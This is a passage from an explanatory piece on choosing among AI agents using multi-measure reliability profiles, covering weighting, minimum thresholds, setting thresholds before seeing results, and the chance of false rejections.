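A set of twelve scores, or a *profile*, contains more information than average reward, but someone still has to decide what to do with it. These are the tracker's three top-ranked agents:

| Rank | Success rate | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Safety | Overall |
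|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.6% | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 79.0% | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 80.0% | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The overall score gives three groups equal weight, and the ranking of these agents depends on that choice. If a company doesn't need the agents' stated confidence and leaves out predictability, the second agent moves ahead of the first. The third agent ranks last despite having the best success rate, robustness and safety.

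The profile is still useful because it shows the trade-offs the company would be making. Some comparisons need no weights. For example, the second-ranked agent beats the eighth-ranked one on success rate and all four group scores. Rabanser and colleagues encourage users to change the weights or drop measures that don't suit the job. Consistency matters for an agent that decides refunds, but a brainstorming tool should produce different ideas each time.

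A company can set a minimum for each important measure, like the limit on the tail described earlier, instead of weighting the measures. It can then choose the agent with the highest average reward among those that meet every minimum. The minimums can depend on how much independence the agent will have. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as a coding assistant whose work a person reviews, but may not be acceptable if it acts without review.

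It also matters whether the company chooses the minimums before or after it sees the results. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had favourable test scores and user reactions, but some doubts from expert testers. It decided how much each counted only after seeing them all. It has since committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good, and to treating testers' impressions as possible grounds for blocking one.

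Strict minimums can also reject acceptable agents. If an acceptable agent had an independent 5% chance of missing each of twelve minimums through bad luck in testing, it would miss at least one 46% of the time. If this happens repeatedly, a company may start to waive the results. It can reduce the problem by setting minimums only for failures serious enough to stop a release, and by testing those with enough runs to distinguish poor performance from bad luck.
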